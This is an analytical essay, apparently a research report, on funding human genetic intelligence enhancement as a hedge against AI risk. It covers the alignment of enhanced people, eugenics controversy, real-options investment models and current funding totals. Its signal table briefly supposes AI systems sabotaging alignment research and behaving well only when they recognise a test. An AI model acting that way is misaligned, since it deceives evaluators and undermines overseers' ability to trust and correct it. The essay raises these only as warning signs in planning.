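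His own list includes an opposite effect. AI companies might hurry because they fear that enhanced people will replace or stop them, and a country might rush towards AGI because a rival has an enhancement programme that it won't share. Both this effect and the weaker motive could appear years before any enhanced child grows up, so they could change the risk even if the hedge itself comes too late. Neither has visibly influenced anyone's AI programme yet.

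### Whether anyone could trust greatly enhanced people

Beren Millidge, the AI researcher who expects enhancement to take at least 40 years, thinks enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. Developers know an AI's training data and learning algorithm. They can copy it, pause it, return it to an earlier version and partly read its thoughts. None of this is possible with a person. Humans have selfish drives, power tends to corrupt them, and clever sociopaths can already deceive everyone around them. Genes give only crude control over character, and each experiment takes about 20 years. Every enhanced person would be different, so success with one would not guarantee success with the next. If people can't align AI despite those advantages, he sees no hope of aligning greatly enhanced humans.

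This contradicts the claim in If Anyone Builds It that humans come "pre-aligned". Millidge replies that the values people most want AI to have are largely cultural, and that language models learn them well from text. He also thinks human values have changed so much over history that nobody should expect enhanced people's values to stay fixed.

*Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* responds to Millidge by arguing that a slightly changed human growing up in a slightly changed society should have values close to ours, whereas an AI differs from us in far more ways. Enhanced people would need the same air, food and laws as everyone else, and would grow up in many families and countries instead of belonging to one company. The essay is meant to list only the advantages of the human path, and it allows that both paths may be bad.

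How much weight Millidge's argument deserves depends on the level of enhancement. Repeated selection with today's scores might produce children with an average IQ of about 150. Millions of people with IQs that high are already alive, and the law and their neighbours deal with them as they do with anyone else. One commenter on the essay suggests it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could handle them. Among the 1,000 people in the earlier example, that would be ten. Millidge is thinking of something closer to ten million enhanced children a year, and the same rate would then add 100,000 psychopaths a year to a group that was taking over the economy. His argument loses most of its force for a program the size of a hedge, because society wouldn't have to hand its future to the enhanced people.

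The concern regains much of its force at Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations above the mean. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in 700 billion would reach that level naturally, so nobody has any experience of such people. The genetic scores might fail there, and so might the assumption that small changes to a person bring small changes in values. The concern grows at still higher levels. In the discussion of *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a gene-editing entrepreneur claims that existing human variation contains enough variants for a predicted IQ of 1,700. He concedes that such a number may have no real meaning and that even 300 would probably require other changes to human nature. He expects smarter people to be better at manipulating others. He would like to reduce sociopathic tendencies by editing, but says that the genetics of personality involve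 more interactions and need larger studies.

People enhanced to an IQ of around 150 may be no better than today's scientists at seeing the danger, so Kennedy's worry applies to them, though Millidge's hardly does. People enhanced far beyond von Neumann's level might have the judgement that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, but nobody could confirm it in advance. The safest approach is to increase the level slowly and watch each group grow up. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* rightly counts that slowness as an advantage, but each step would add about twenty years to a hedge that is already late.

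### The children, unequal access and eugenics

None of the children can consent, and they would bear the consequences of any mistake. In the same discussion of editing, a reader who has had psychosis says that greater analytic ability made the delusions far worse, and fears that a more powerful mind could suffer more elaborate terrors. The entrepreneur replies that mental illness generally becomes rarer as IQ rises, and that parents could also select against it. That is reasonable within the normal IQ range, but it doesn't show that people outside that range would be safe. Chickens bred to be enormous have many health problems, though breeders could have chosen healthier birds if they had wanted to.

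Enhancement could also change family life. Zucco points out that children can now blame only chance for their traits, but in future could blame their parents, including parents who chose not to enhance them. Benson-Tilsen agrees that this is probably true overall and says he would accept this downside as a parent, though it would affect his children as well.

The hedge also works only if enough of the children choose to become alignment researchers, but Benson-Tilsen says they should do what they want. A funder might improve the ratio in the break-even condition by pushing them towards alignment research, but that would mean having children made for someone else's purpose. A decent programme therefore has to accept whatever ratio results from the children's free choices.

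Benson-Tilsen expects wealthy and unusual people to get access first and prices to fall later. He thinks parents would use the technology to very different degrees, and that genetic scores leave so much to chance that the result would be a broad continuum rather than a separate class. Access also depends on ancestry, since scientists have to collect genetic data and build new scores for different ancestry groups, as he acknowledges. His claim elsewhere that reprogenetics is "orthogonal to ancestry groups" can't be true in practice until those scores exist. Anomaly and Johnson include discrimination against disabled or unenhanced people among the moral concerns that opponents raise. Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, considers whether radical enhancement could speed up the change into a new species.

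The charge of eugenics has a historical basis. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, his attempt to answer it, Benson-Tilsen notes that eugenic ideology motivated forced sterilisation, euthanasia and racial discrimination. He wants individual couples to decide and opposes any state policy that pays or pressures certain people to have children or not to have them. He also avoids the word "enhancement" because it assumes a shared idea of what is better.

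In the *New cause area* discussion, titotal accepts Benson-Tilsen's intentions but objects that he won't be in charge. In titotal's example, if Bulgarians embraced the technology and Romanians banned it, Bulgarians would come to see Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly, as groups have done throughout history. Benson-Tilsen answers that enhanced children would vary too much to form a distinct group. But this variation may not prevent discrimination, which has often relied on categories that matched almost no real difference. Benson-Tilsen's better answer is to make access wide and have a diverse democracy develop the technology first. Zucco still expects dictatorships to impose traits that make them more competitive, and Benson-Tilsen says he would oppose any work on a genetic score for obedience.

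### What the controversy could cost a funder

The philosopher David Thorstad has written a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism, about "human biodiversity", which he describes as the latest form of race science. In *Blog update*, Thorstad (2024) says the series covers the influence of human biodiversity on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and on neighbouring communities, as well as the harm done by debating it. Much of the money for AI safety comes from these communities. One reader calls his treatment of the writer Scott Alexander unfair and unethical, partly because it opens with an allegedly leaked private email. Thorstad says human biodiversity plays a smaller role in much of effective altruism than among the rationalists, a related community.

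Some of the evidence concerns enhancement directly. Asked for examples of controversial speakers at Manifest, a forecasting conference, Thorstad listed Jonathan Anomaly, now of Herasight, for 2023 and 2024, but didn't include what Anomaly said there. An attendee's account, *my experience at the controversial manifest 2024*, says a significant number of people came mainly for controversial topics, above all eugenics. Biopolitical Times' *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* says effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism all have "strong links to eugenics". It also discusses what it calls a blatantly racist email by Nick Bostrom, one of the two people who proposed iterated embryo selection.

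This has already driven away people whom a safety funder would want. In *why so many racists at manifest*, a professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank says he would normally be enthusiastic about the conference but stays away because of some of the attendees. *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* describes its writer's shame at admitting to being an effective altruist in polite company. In the *New cause area* discussion, a critic called huw argues that reopening the subject damages the movement's health work in poorer countries and puts off members of many racial groups, even if nobody mentions race. Benson-Tilsen says this makes total sense and that he would like to hear from such people.

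These are individual accounts and don't show how many partners a funder would lose by making a grant, but even a small loss could matter. A funder who spends $100 million on other safety work gains ten basis points at the earlier invented price of $10 million per basis point. If a reputation for funding enhancement made that work 5% less effective, the funder would lose half a basis point, nearly as much as the 0.6 basis points estimated for a grant that brings enhancement forward by six months. A donor with no other programmes would lose much less.

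Backlash could also slow the technology. Benson-Tilsen estimates that about 45% of the public supports using it to prevent disease and 30% supports using it to raise intelligence, with the rest opposed, so the use the hedge depends on seems to be the less popular one. The Hastings Center notes that most European countries already restrict genetic testing of embryos to major diseases. If a badly handled grant had a 10% chance of provoking a ban that delayed the technology by five years, the expected delay would be six months, enough to cancel the acceleration the grant had paid for.

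Zucco recommends starting with disease and leaving personality and appearance for later, because advocating everything at once could lead people to reject all of it, as happened with genetically modified food in many places. Benson-Tilsen prefers to discuss all the uses openly now, because people will think of them anyway. His approach is more honest, and a funder whose real aim is AI safety would look much worse if it had talked only about disease. But a funder can discuss every use without paying for all of them, and supporting work on safety and equal access would reduce some of these problems.

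### What would show that the sign is negative

On the arguments so far, a four in five chance that strong enhancement would lower AI risk seems reasonable, though it is a judgement and not a measurement. Several observations should reduce it:

- Among young people who go into AI, the most able are no more likely than the rest to choose safety, and this doesn't change as warnings become more familiar. A funder could survey mathematics and science prizewinners to find out.
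- The genetic variants that raise intelligence scores also turn out to raise the risk of psychosis, or of callous and domineering behaviour. Researchers could look for this in existing data before anyone uses the stronger methods.
- AI companies or governments start to cite enhancement as a reason to move faster, or companies begin to sponsor enhanced children.
- During a pause, small groups with ordinary computers make important progress towards AGI. This would mean that brilliant theorists had become the main threat to the pause.
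- Enhanced children prove more reckless or more overconfident than their unenhanced siblings.

The survey and the genetic study could each produce results within a few years. The comparison between siblings would be much more convincing, but on the middle timeline it can't begin until the 2040s, when most of the money for developing the technology will already have been spent.

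## Whether to invest now or wait for evidence

Evidence about AI will arrive much sooner than evidence about enhanced children. By the early 2030s a funder should know far more about whether AI systems can make their successors safe, and whether governments will slow AI development. Waiting until then could avoid paying for an unnecessary hedge, but a programme that starts only after a warning will finish later than one already under way.

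Economists have studied this kind of choice for fifty years. They call the right to invest later, without any obligation to do so, a real option. Its option value is how much more that right is worth than deciding everything today.

### The value of waiting

Suppose, with invented figures, that a canal through a wetland would cost $100 million and its benefits are equally likely to be worth $180 million or $60 million. Building it today has an expected gain of $20 million. If a study due next year will show which figure is right, the government can wait and build only if the benefits are worth $180 million, for an expected gain of $40 million. The option to wait is worth the extra $20 million, so building today is a mistake even though the expected benefits exceed the cost.

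Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this idea for decisions about developing natural land. They showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for postponing irreversible development. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that this result assumes the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. The OECD's conditions for this kind of option value are uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

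Grants for enhancement meet all three conditions. Nobody knows whether the world will need enhancement as a hedge, a funder can't recover money spent on cell biology, and new information about AI will arrive whether or not anyone does embryo research.

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated how far the benefits should exceed the cost before an investor goes ahead. In the simplest version of their model the cost is fixed, the benefits rise and fall at random, the option never expires, and the project is complete as soon as the investor pays. The investor should wait until the benefits are ε / (ε − 1) times the cost, where ε is the positive solution of

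ρ = ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε

Here ρ is the discount rate, σ is the volatility of the benefits and α is their average growth rate. With a discount rate of 4%, a volatility of 20% and no growth, ε is 2, so the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck built a general theory on such results in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the book's concept of option value with the earlier one from environmental economics. Both come from uncertainty combined with irreversibility.

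An earlier version of the model, by McDonald and Siegel (1982), also covers projects whose benefits might suddenly fall to zero. It adds the annual rate at which this happens to the discount rate. In the example above, a rate of 3% lowers the threshold for investing now from 2 times the cost to 1.7 times, and a rate of 20% lowers it to 1.33 times. An AI catastrophe would wipe out the benefits of enhancement in this way, so a high hazard rate weakens the case for waiting. But the same hazard also makes the benefits much smaller, so it doesn't strengthen the case for spending.

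### Projects that take years to finish

*Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* (Majd and Pindyck, 1985) considers a factory that costs $6 million and earns nothing until it is finished. The company can spend at most $1 million a year, so construction takes at least six years, and each payment buys the option to make the next one. In the paper's main example, the company should start only if a finished factory would be worth $11.0 million today. If it could build the factory instantly, $8.6 million would be enough. The required value falls as construction proceeds, reaching $1.8 million when $1 million is left to spend.

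In this model, a long lead time is a reason to demand more of a project before starting it, because the company misses years of income while it builds. A long lead time is therefore not in itself a reason to start early. Majd and Pindyck also assumed that the company can stop and restart at no cost, although they noted that a real company would have to maintain a half-built factory and keep its workers.

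Long lead times can favour investing earlier if a shortage would do serious harm. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company facing uncertain demand, for which unmet demand costs two and a half times as much as the same amount of idle capacity. If a power station takes one year to build, the main risk is building one the company won't need, and raising uncertainty about demand from almost nothing to a high level delays the next station by about a year. If a station takes eight years, the company also risks a shortage it can't fix quickly, and more uncertainty makes it start building slightly earlier.

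Bar-Ilan and Strange had reached a similar conclusion in 1996 with a more standard model. Sødal (2001), in *Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags*, reported an error affecting all their numerical results and argued that some of their conclusions needed changing. The basic effect, that uncertainty can speed up investment, seems to survive, since the electricity model produces it independently. But *Time-to-build and the inverse U-shape investment-uncertainty relationship*, which solves a modified version of the 1996 model algebraically, shows that the effect occurs only if the delay is long enough, and only up to a certain level of uncertainty.

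The effect of delay on when to invest also depends on other assumptions. *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013) finds that a longer delay normally raises the bar for investing, but that this can reverse if the project is easy enough to undo or its value is growing fast enough. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) studies an investor who doesn't trust any single set of probabilities and plans for the worst plausible one. Many funders have a similar distrust of AI forecasts. The paper finds that such an investor should wait longer than the standard theory recommends if the delay is long and the distrust is deep.

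Enhancement resembles the power station in that nobody can produce enhanced researchers quickly if the world turns out to need them, and the shortage could be fatal. But the electricity company knows it will eventually use any station it builds, because demand grows on average every year, whereas a funder may never need the hedge. The electricity model therefore supports some early spending on enhancement, but not building everything in advance.

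### Information that has to be bought

A funder who waits will learn about AI, but finding out whether repeated selection produces healthy monkeys requires someone to pay for the experiment. Majd and Pindyck describe a model by Roberts and Weitzman (1981) in which each stage of a project reduces uncertainty about what the finished project will be worth. Because the investor can stop after any stage, starting may be worthwhile even when the project as a whole looks like a loss.

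*A model of sequential investment* combines this kind of staging with long delays. It considers a project with two stages, each of which takes time. If the delays are long, and prices are very uncertain, and the investor can suspend the work, then the bar for the first stage is lower than for the second. The investor may therefore make an "exploratory" investment without being ready to commit to the rest.

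A funder could compromise by paying now for cheap early work on enhancement that takes a long time or answers an important question, and delaying the expensive work until there is better evidence about AI.

### Three strategies

A funder can wait for a warning before starting, seed the field now and expand after a warning, or build everything now. A warning is useful only if it shows both that AI-assisted alignment has failed and that there is still time for the hedge to mature.

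Let *q* be the chance of such a warning, *S* the cost of the seed grants and *K* the cost of the full programme that follows. The benefit if the warning comes is V_L for a late start, V_E for a seeded start and V_F for a full start today. Each is measured against leaving the technology to the companies and academics who would work on it anyway. For now, suppose that *K* is the same for all three strategies and that the hedge has no value unless a warning comes. The expected net benefits are then:

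- waiting: *q*(V_L − *K*)
- seeding: *q*(V_E − *K*) − *S*
- building everything now: *q*V_F − *K* − *S*

Subtracting the value of waiting from that of seeding leaves *q*(V_E − V_L) − *S*, because the cost of the later programme cancels. Seeding is therefore better than waiting when

*S* < *q*(V_E − V_L)

In words, the seed grants must cost less than the head start they provide, multiplied by the chance that anyone will use it.

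Subtracting the value of seeding from that of building everything now leaves *q*(V_F − V_E) − (1 − *q*)*K*. Building everything now is therefore better when

(1 − *q*)*K* < *q*(V_F − V_E)

The left side is the money wasted on the full programme if no warning comes, and the right side is the expected benefit of the years gained by starting at full size.

Both comparisons assume that expanding is worthwhile after the warning. If V_L is less than *K*, a funder who waited should still do nothing when the warning comes. In that case waiting is worth zero, and seeding is better only if it is worth more than zero.

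### A case in money

In the earlier example with a fast and a slow world, alignment fails in half of all futures, and one failure in five happens in the slow world, where almost all the value of enhancement lies. The futures that matter therefore have a total chance of 10%. Suppose that all of them produce a clear warning in about 2031, which makes *q* 10%. (A few would end in catastrophe before then. That lowers *q* and raises the three benefits in the same proportion, so it hardly changes the result.)

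In such a future, each year of acceleration is worth about 12 basis points, after allowing for the chances that strong enhancement works and that enhanced people make the difference. If nobody funds a programme, the first enhanced researchers start work in 2061. A full programme started today saves five years, as before, so they start in 2056. Suppose that a programme started in 2031 saves two years on its own, or three if seed grants have already trained the teams and begun the slowest studies. They then start in 2059 without the seed grants, or 2058 with them.

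The funder values a basis point at $10 million, the invented price used earlier for other safety work. The full programme costs $100 million and the seed grants cost $10 million over five years, both also invented. In millions of dollars:

| | Wait | Seed, then expand | Build everything now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years saved if the warning comes | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Benefit if the warning comes | 240 | 360 | 630 |
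| Spent whether or not it comes | 0 | 10 | 110 |
| Spent only if it comes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| **Expected net benefit** | **14** | **16** | **−47** |

Seeding is slightly better than waiting. A funder should pay at most $12 million for the head start (10% of $120 million), and the grants cost $10 million. Building everything now would make sense only if the full programme cost less than $30 million.

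The ranking depends on what a basis point is worth to the funder. Seeding is better than waiting if a basis point is worth more than about $8 million, and building everything now is best above about $33 million. A funder who already pays more than $33 million per basis point for other safety work could therefore reasonably build everything now. Below about $4 million, a late programme would not be worth its cost even after a clear warning.

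The table overstates the expected loss from building everything now, because the funder could stop halfway. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* includes an option to abandon a project between the decision to invest and the project's completion. If half of the $100 million remains unspent in 2031, and the funder stops unless the warning has come, the expected loss falls from $47 million to $2 million. That is still $18 million worse than seeding.

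The table also slightly undervalues seeding because it leaves out what the funder would learn from the early work. The benefits already assume a 50% chance that strong enhancement works. If studies funded by the seed grants settled that question before 2031, the funder would avoid wasting $100 million in half of the cases where a warning comes. This is worth 10% × 50% × $100 million, or $5 million, and would raise the most a funder should pay for the seed from $12 million to $17 million. A $10 million programme is unlikely to settle the question completely, but grants that test the most doubtful step would capture part of this value.

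### What would change the result

The 10% chance of a useful warning assumes that alignment is equally likely to fail in fast and slow worlds, but the chance depends on why it fails. The earlier figures for a failure of trust give a chance of only 2%, so the seed is worth at most $2.4 million. The figures for weak AI give 18% and a limit of about $22 million. A funder who thinks a failure of trust is twice as likely as weak AI should use about 7%, which gives a limit of just under $9 million. That is slightly less than the cost of the grants in the example, before counting any value of information.

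If we include the earlier 2% annual chance that somebody else makes AI safe, all three benefits fall by almost two-thirds. A late start is worth about $83 million, less than the $100 million it costs, and even the seeded strategy loses about $7 million. A funder who includes this chance would need a cheaper programme or a higher value per basis point to justify investing.

If the warning comes in 2036 instead of 2031, much of the laboratory work will already be finished or stuck, and a new programme might save only half a year, or a year and a half with seed grants. The late programme is then no longer worth $100 million, and seeding loses $2 million. Seed grants can preserve a head start, but they can't replace five more years of full funding.

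There may be no warning, because a lab that wrongly believes it has solved alignment won't announce a failure. If only half of the futures that matter produce a warning, waiting is worth $7 million. Seeding is worth about $6 million, assuming the grants save half a year even if nobody expands on them. Building everything now is still worth −$47 million, because it never depended on a warning. That is its real advantage, but at $10 million per basis point it isn't large enough to make the strategy worthwhile.

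A funder may also expand because of a warning that turns out to be wrong. If false warnings are as likely as true ones, waiting and seeding each lose another $10 million on average, leaving $4 million for waiting and $6 million for seeding. After an ambiguous warning, the funder should therefore release part of the money, and the rest if the warning is confirmed.

If seed grants save six months instead of a year, they are worth at most $6 million. The best candidates for these grants are tasks that more money could not speed up later, such as following monkeys over two generations.

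Frozen cells can be stored, but scientists take other jobs, and much of what they know about growing delicate cells is not written down. Suppose a funder spends the whole $10 million in two years, and a fifth of the remaining head start is lost in each of the three years before the warning. About half of it is left, so the grants are again worth only about $6 million. Spending $2 million a year for five years would avoid most of this loss and let the funder stop sooner.

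AI might make biology cheaper and halve the cost of the later programme by 2031. This weakens the case for building everything now, since the funder would pay today's price for work that might soon cost less. It doesn't directly affect the choice between seeding and waiting, because the funder would pay the lower price either way. But if AI could quickly redo the early laboratory work, it would wipe out the head start from seeding, which is another reason to seed long animal studies rather than routine laboratory work.

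At $10 million per basis point, seeding is better than building everything now in all of these cases. The choice between seeding and waiting is much closer, and depends on whether a few million dollars can save a year. A funder should wait if they can't name the specific delay that a seed grant would remove.

### When to expand, hold or stop

Learning that AI is advancing slowly strengthens the case for expanding the programme more than learning that alignment has failed. Suppose a funder learns in 2031 that AI-assisted alignment has failed, but learns nothing about how fast AI is advancing. The chance that it is advancing slowly is still only one in five, so a seeded programme is worth 20% of $360 million, or $72 million, which does not justify spending another $100 million. If the funder instead learns that AI is advancing slowly, but not whether alignment will fail, the chance of failure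 is one in two. The programme is then worth $180 million, which justifies the expansion before anyone has seen alignment fail.

This calculation again assumes that alignment is as likely to fail in a slow world as in a fast one. If it fails in only 10% of slow worlds, the second figure drops to $36 million, and the funder should wait for evidence of both a slow world and failing alignment. Still, dramatic news about misbehaving AI is by itself a poor reason to expand, although it is the news most likely to make donors act.

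The signals below are ones that an outsider could observe. The thresholds are judgements.

| Signal | Response | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China halt frontier training, and inspectors confirm for two years that they are complying | Expand | Small groups may keep improving algorithms where inspectors can't see them |
| AI capabilities barely improve for three years while spending on AI continues to rise | Expand if the biology is on schedule | One new idea could end the plateau, or the tests may have stopped measuring what matters |
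| Several labs stop relying on AI for alignment research after finding sabotage | Hold, and expand only if there is also evidence of time | Developers may fix the fault within months, or the failure may leave no time for any hedge |
| Repeated selection produces healthy monkeys | Hold, but prepare to expand | A method that works in animals may take many more years in people, as lab-made eggs have |
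| Independent evaluators predict how several new generations of AI will behave, and the predictions prove correct | Reduce the seed, then stop | AI that recognises a test may behave well only during tests |
| Companies or governments start paying for repeated selection and long animal studies | Stop funding the same work | They may pay only for the parts that help infertile couples |
| Seeded teams miss the same major milestone twice | Stop funding that method | A different method might still work |

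Whatever the news about AI, the programme should stop if there are signs that enhancement would raise the risk, such as a strong genetic link between intelligence scores and psychosis. Such signs can also mislead, since an early genetic finding may disappear in a larger study. Pausing funding while researchers repeat the work would do much less harm than ignoring a true result.

Fast AI progress without a pause is a reason to cut the programme to its cheapest and slowest studies, but not to stop it unless the funder has almost ruled out a slow world. If such progress lowers the chance of a slow world from 20% to 5%, the most that the seed is worth falls from $12 million to $3 million. If the funder stopped and forecasts of imminent AGI then proved wrong, the teams would already have dispersed.

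If none of these signals appears, the funder should continue the seed grants at about $2 million a year and review them annually. Waiting can easily become a habit, because a warning could always come the next year. At each review, the funder should re-estimate how much time another year of grants would save, and let the grants end if it is less than about two months. At $10 million per basis point and a 10% chance of a warning, saving two months is worth about $2 million.

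People who have paid for a hedge have a motive to see warning signs that justify it. A funder can guard against this by writing down the thresholds for evidence before making the first grant, and by asking someone with no stake in enhancement to decide whether developments in AI or biology have met them.

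## What is spent now and what more money could buy

Seed grants of $2 million a year would be small in most areas of science, but in enhancement they would match the low end of the largest organised grant round so far. Giving of this kind is only a small part of the money that might help, because governments and companies pay for much of the same biology for other reasons. A funder should separately count gifts motivated by AI risk, research with other aims, and commercial investment.

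### Giving because of AI risk

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $2–4 million in its 2026 enhancement round, the same as in parallel rounds for climate change and animal welfare. Charities and companies could apply, and a company could receive a grant or an investment. The round covers technical research on human self-enhancement in general and philosophical work on how people should use it, so some of the money may fund work that has little to do with intelligence.

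The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce the results of its enhancement round by the end of November 2026. It had not done so by 1 November, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of the main donors to AI safety. The round may well give out more than planned. The fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* show that every round from late 2022 to 2024 exceeded its estimate. The closest precedent is a 2024 round on hardware safeguards for AI chips, which gave $4.1 million after an estimate of $1–4 million. One track of the 2026 main round gave $31 million after an estimate of $2–4 million, but a second large donor had joined that round, whereas Jaan Tallinn is the only funder of the enhancement round.

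The Berkeley Genomics Project has far less money. Benson-Tilsen's Manifund account lists 24 donations to the project between about March 2025 and January 2026, totaling $106,502. One gift of $75,000 makes up 70% of that, and the median donation was about $200. The project may have other income. In 2025 its two founders held a summit for more than 100 scientists, entrepreneurs and parents, and published articles on methods and ethics.

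A third item is harder to classify. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, about 2% of that year's recommendations. Ovelle's chief scientist hopes to grow eggs and sperm for infertile people, according to the Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish*. The announcement lists the grant as general support and doesn't mention AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) breaks down the same grants, assigning about $29 million to AI and putting fertility in a small group of miscellaneous causes.

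More money may come from Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making process with an expected first round of about $45 million. Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares are three of its fifteen evaluators. But it had published no list of grants by 1 November, and most of its applicants presumably work on AI itself.

### Research with other aims

Governments and medical charities pay for a great deal of research in reproductive biology, human genetics and neuroscience. Nearly all of it would happen even if nobody worried about AI, and some of it is essential to reprogenetics.

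Any total for spending on enhancement depends almost entirely on what counts. The US National Institutes of Health alone spends more than $40 billion a year on medical research. If 0.1% of that helped enhancement, the total would be about $40 million a year, and if 1% did, it would be about $400 million. It is hard to say which is closer, because a study of why eggs fail to mature, for example, might turn out to be crucial or irrelevant.

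US law bars federal funding for research on editing embryos, Mother Jones reports, so private investors largely decide the direction of that work. A private donor could pay for experiments that federal grants can't cover, although much of the work on chromosomes and stem cells doesn't require embryos.

### Investment in companies

The largest known investment in heritable gene editing is $30 million in Preventive, a company founded in 2025, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. Its backers include Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive says it works only on hereditary disease, according to KQED. Its founder thinks embryo editing could one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000 per cycle.

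Other editing companies have struggled. Manhattan Genomics (first called Manhattan Project) did not tell NPR (2025) how much it had raised or from whom. Bootstrap Bio was still looking for investors in June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). Both have since closed. They cited money problems and internal conflict, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, then launched Origin Genomics in March 2026 to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases. It was still active in September, when *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) described its plan to show that the benefits of such editing outweigh the risks.

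Fertility companies raise more. Gameto raised $44 million in August 2025 for a late-stage trial of a treatment that would make egg freezing easier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gameto Raises $44 Million to Test Egg-Freezing Therapy in US* (2025). Femtech Insider puts its total funding at $127 million. The treatment uses ovarian support cells made from stem cells to mature a patient's own eggs outside her body. It is unrelated to intelligence, but researchers trying to make eggs from scratch need similar support cells, so some of what Gameto learns could help them. Conception, which makes early eggs from blood cells, had raised about $20 million in its first years. Tallinn was one of its investors, so he has funded the field as both a donor and a shareholder.

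The embryo-testing company Nucleus began with a seed round of $3.5 million and now offers predictions of IQ and hundreds of other traits for a few thousand dollars on top of the cost of IVF. A full account of commercial spending would also include the embryo-testing companies Orchid and Herasight and the brain-interface companies Neuralink and Merge Labs.

One published total is much too high to use. Mother Jones cites a market research firm's figure of $36.5 billion for capital flowing into genetic optimisation start-ups in 2024. ISCT's *Tracking Investment in CGT* (2026) reports about $1.5 billion of venture finance for all cell and gene therapy in the second quarter of 2026, including $230 million for gene editing. Four quarters at that rate would total only $6 billion, most of it for treating existing patients, so the $36.5 billion must cover a far broader market.

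### Why a grand total would mislead

| Kind of money | Recipient | Amount | When | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-risk giving | Enhancement round | $2–4 million | Planned for 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | High for the plan, low for the final sum |
| AI-risk giving | Berkeley Genomics Project | $106,502 | About March 2025 to January 2026 | Benson-Tilsen's account | High, but for one channel only |
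| Unclear | Ovelle Bio | $667,000 | 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | High for the amount, low for any link to AI risk |
| Public and charitable research | Many laboratories | Depends on what counts | Every year | None | Very low |
| Investment | Preventive | $30 million | 2025 | Mother Jones | High |
| Investment | Gameto | $127 million | Total by August 2025 | Femtech Insider | Medium |
| Investment | Nucleus | $3.5 million | Seed round, about 2021 | Mother Jones | High for that round, low as a current total |

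The midpoint of the enhancement round, the Berkeley Genomics Project's donations and the three investments add up to about $164 million. Companies account for 98% of it, and Nucleus is the only one of the three that sells anything related to intelligence. The total makes enhancement look better funded than it is. Gameto's investors, for example, paid for a clinical trial that doesn't test repeated selection or correct the epigenetic marks in selected cells.

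The amounts also cover different periods. Gameto raised its total over several years, while the enhancement round is one year's giving, and companies may take years to spend what they raise. Adding the amounts together could also count some dollars twice, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund can invest in companies. Such an investment would appear once as philanthropy and again in the company's fundraising total.

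### Comparison with AI safety philanthropy

Manifund's bulletin lists 2026 amounts for thirteen AI safety funders that total about $1.85 billion. A $3 million enhancement round is 0.16% of that, and the planned range of $2–4 million is 0.11% to 0.22%.

The largest uncertainty in the $1.85 billion is the $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics. If only half of that goes to AI, the enhancement round's share rises to 0.22%. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate that includes biological and cyber defence, and leaving it out as well would raise the share to 0.27%. Some money appears twice, for example when one listed funder gives to another, but Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture much.

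The 0.16% enhancement share leaves out most government spending and the salaries that AI companies pay their own safety researchers. Including these would lower the share. It also leaves out every company that might help enhancement. Adding Preventive's $30 million to the enhancement side would raise the share to 1.8%, although Preventive says it has no interest in raising intelligence. The share depends heavily on what is counted, and the 0.16% figure is useful mainly because it covers philanthropic spending on both sides.

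AI safety giving is also growing quickly. The same bulletin's figures for 2025 total about $566 million, and $3 million would have been 0.53% of that. The figures omit a few funders, but enhancement giving would probably have had to more than double in a year to keep the same share. Whether the present share is too low depends partly on what more money could buy.

### The projects Benson-Tilsen wants

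In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, Benson-Tilsen, a recommender in the enhancement round, lists what he would like to support. His ideal applicant would explain how a technology could produce strong enhancement, give a detailed roadmap, identify the major obstacles and propose a project that removes some of them. He knows this is unrealistic and would accept a project that did one part well. He suggests finding fields that are already making good progress, then funding the neglected work that would turn their results into strong enhancement.

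Reprogenetics gets the most attention. He wants work on the epigenetics of eggs and sperm, moving and sorting chromosomes, growing and repairing stem cells, microfluidics (devices that handle tiny droplets and single cells), and the statistics of genetic prediction. Epigenetics is the main bottleneck and looks like the best use of a grant. Statistical genetics is the least urgent, since larger studies will continue anyway.

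He has fewer ideas for helping adults. He doesn't know how to accelerate brain interfaces, and first wants an analysis of the research gaps and of how more connections could make a person much smarter. He is interested in work on delivery for adult gene editing, and on how large the gains could be after childhood. He would consider ambitious attempts to return adult brain cells to a more youthful state, but expects a serious risk of mental illness. He is sceptical of brain emulation, which would copy a brain into a computer, mainly because he thinks it is dangerous.

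So the list is weakest on adult methods, which matter most to a funder with short timelines. For these, Benson-Tilsen mostly asks for analysis rather than experiments. That may reflect his expertise, since he says he has thought most about reprogenetics. Such a funder would do better to ask neuroscientists for proposals than to copy his priorities.

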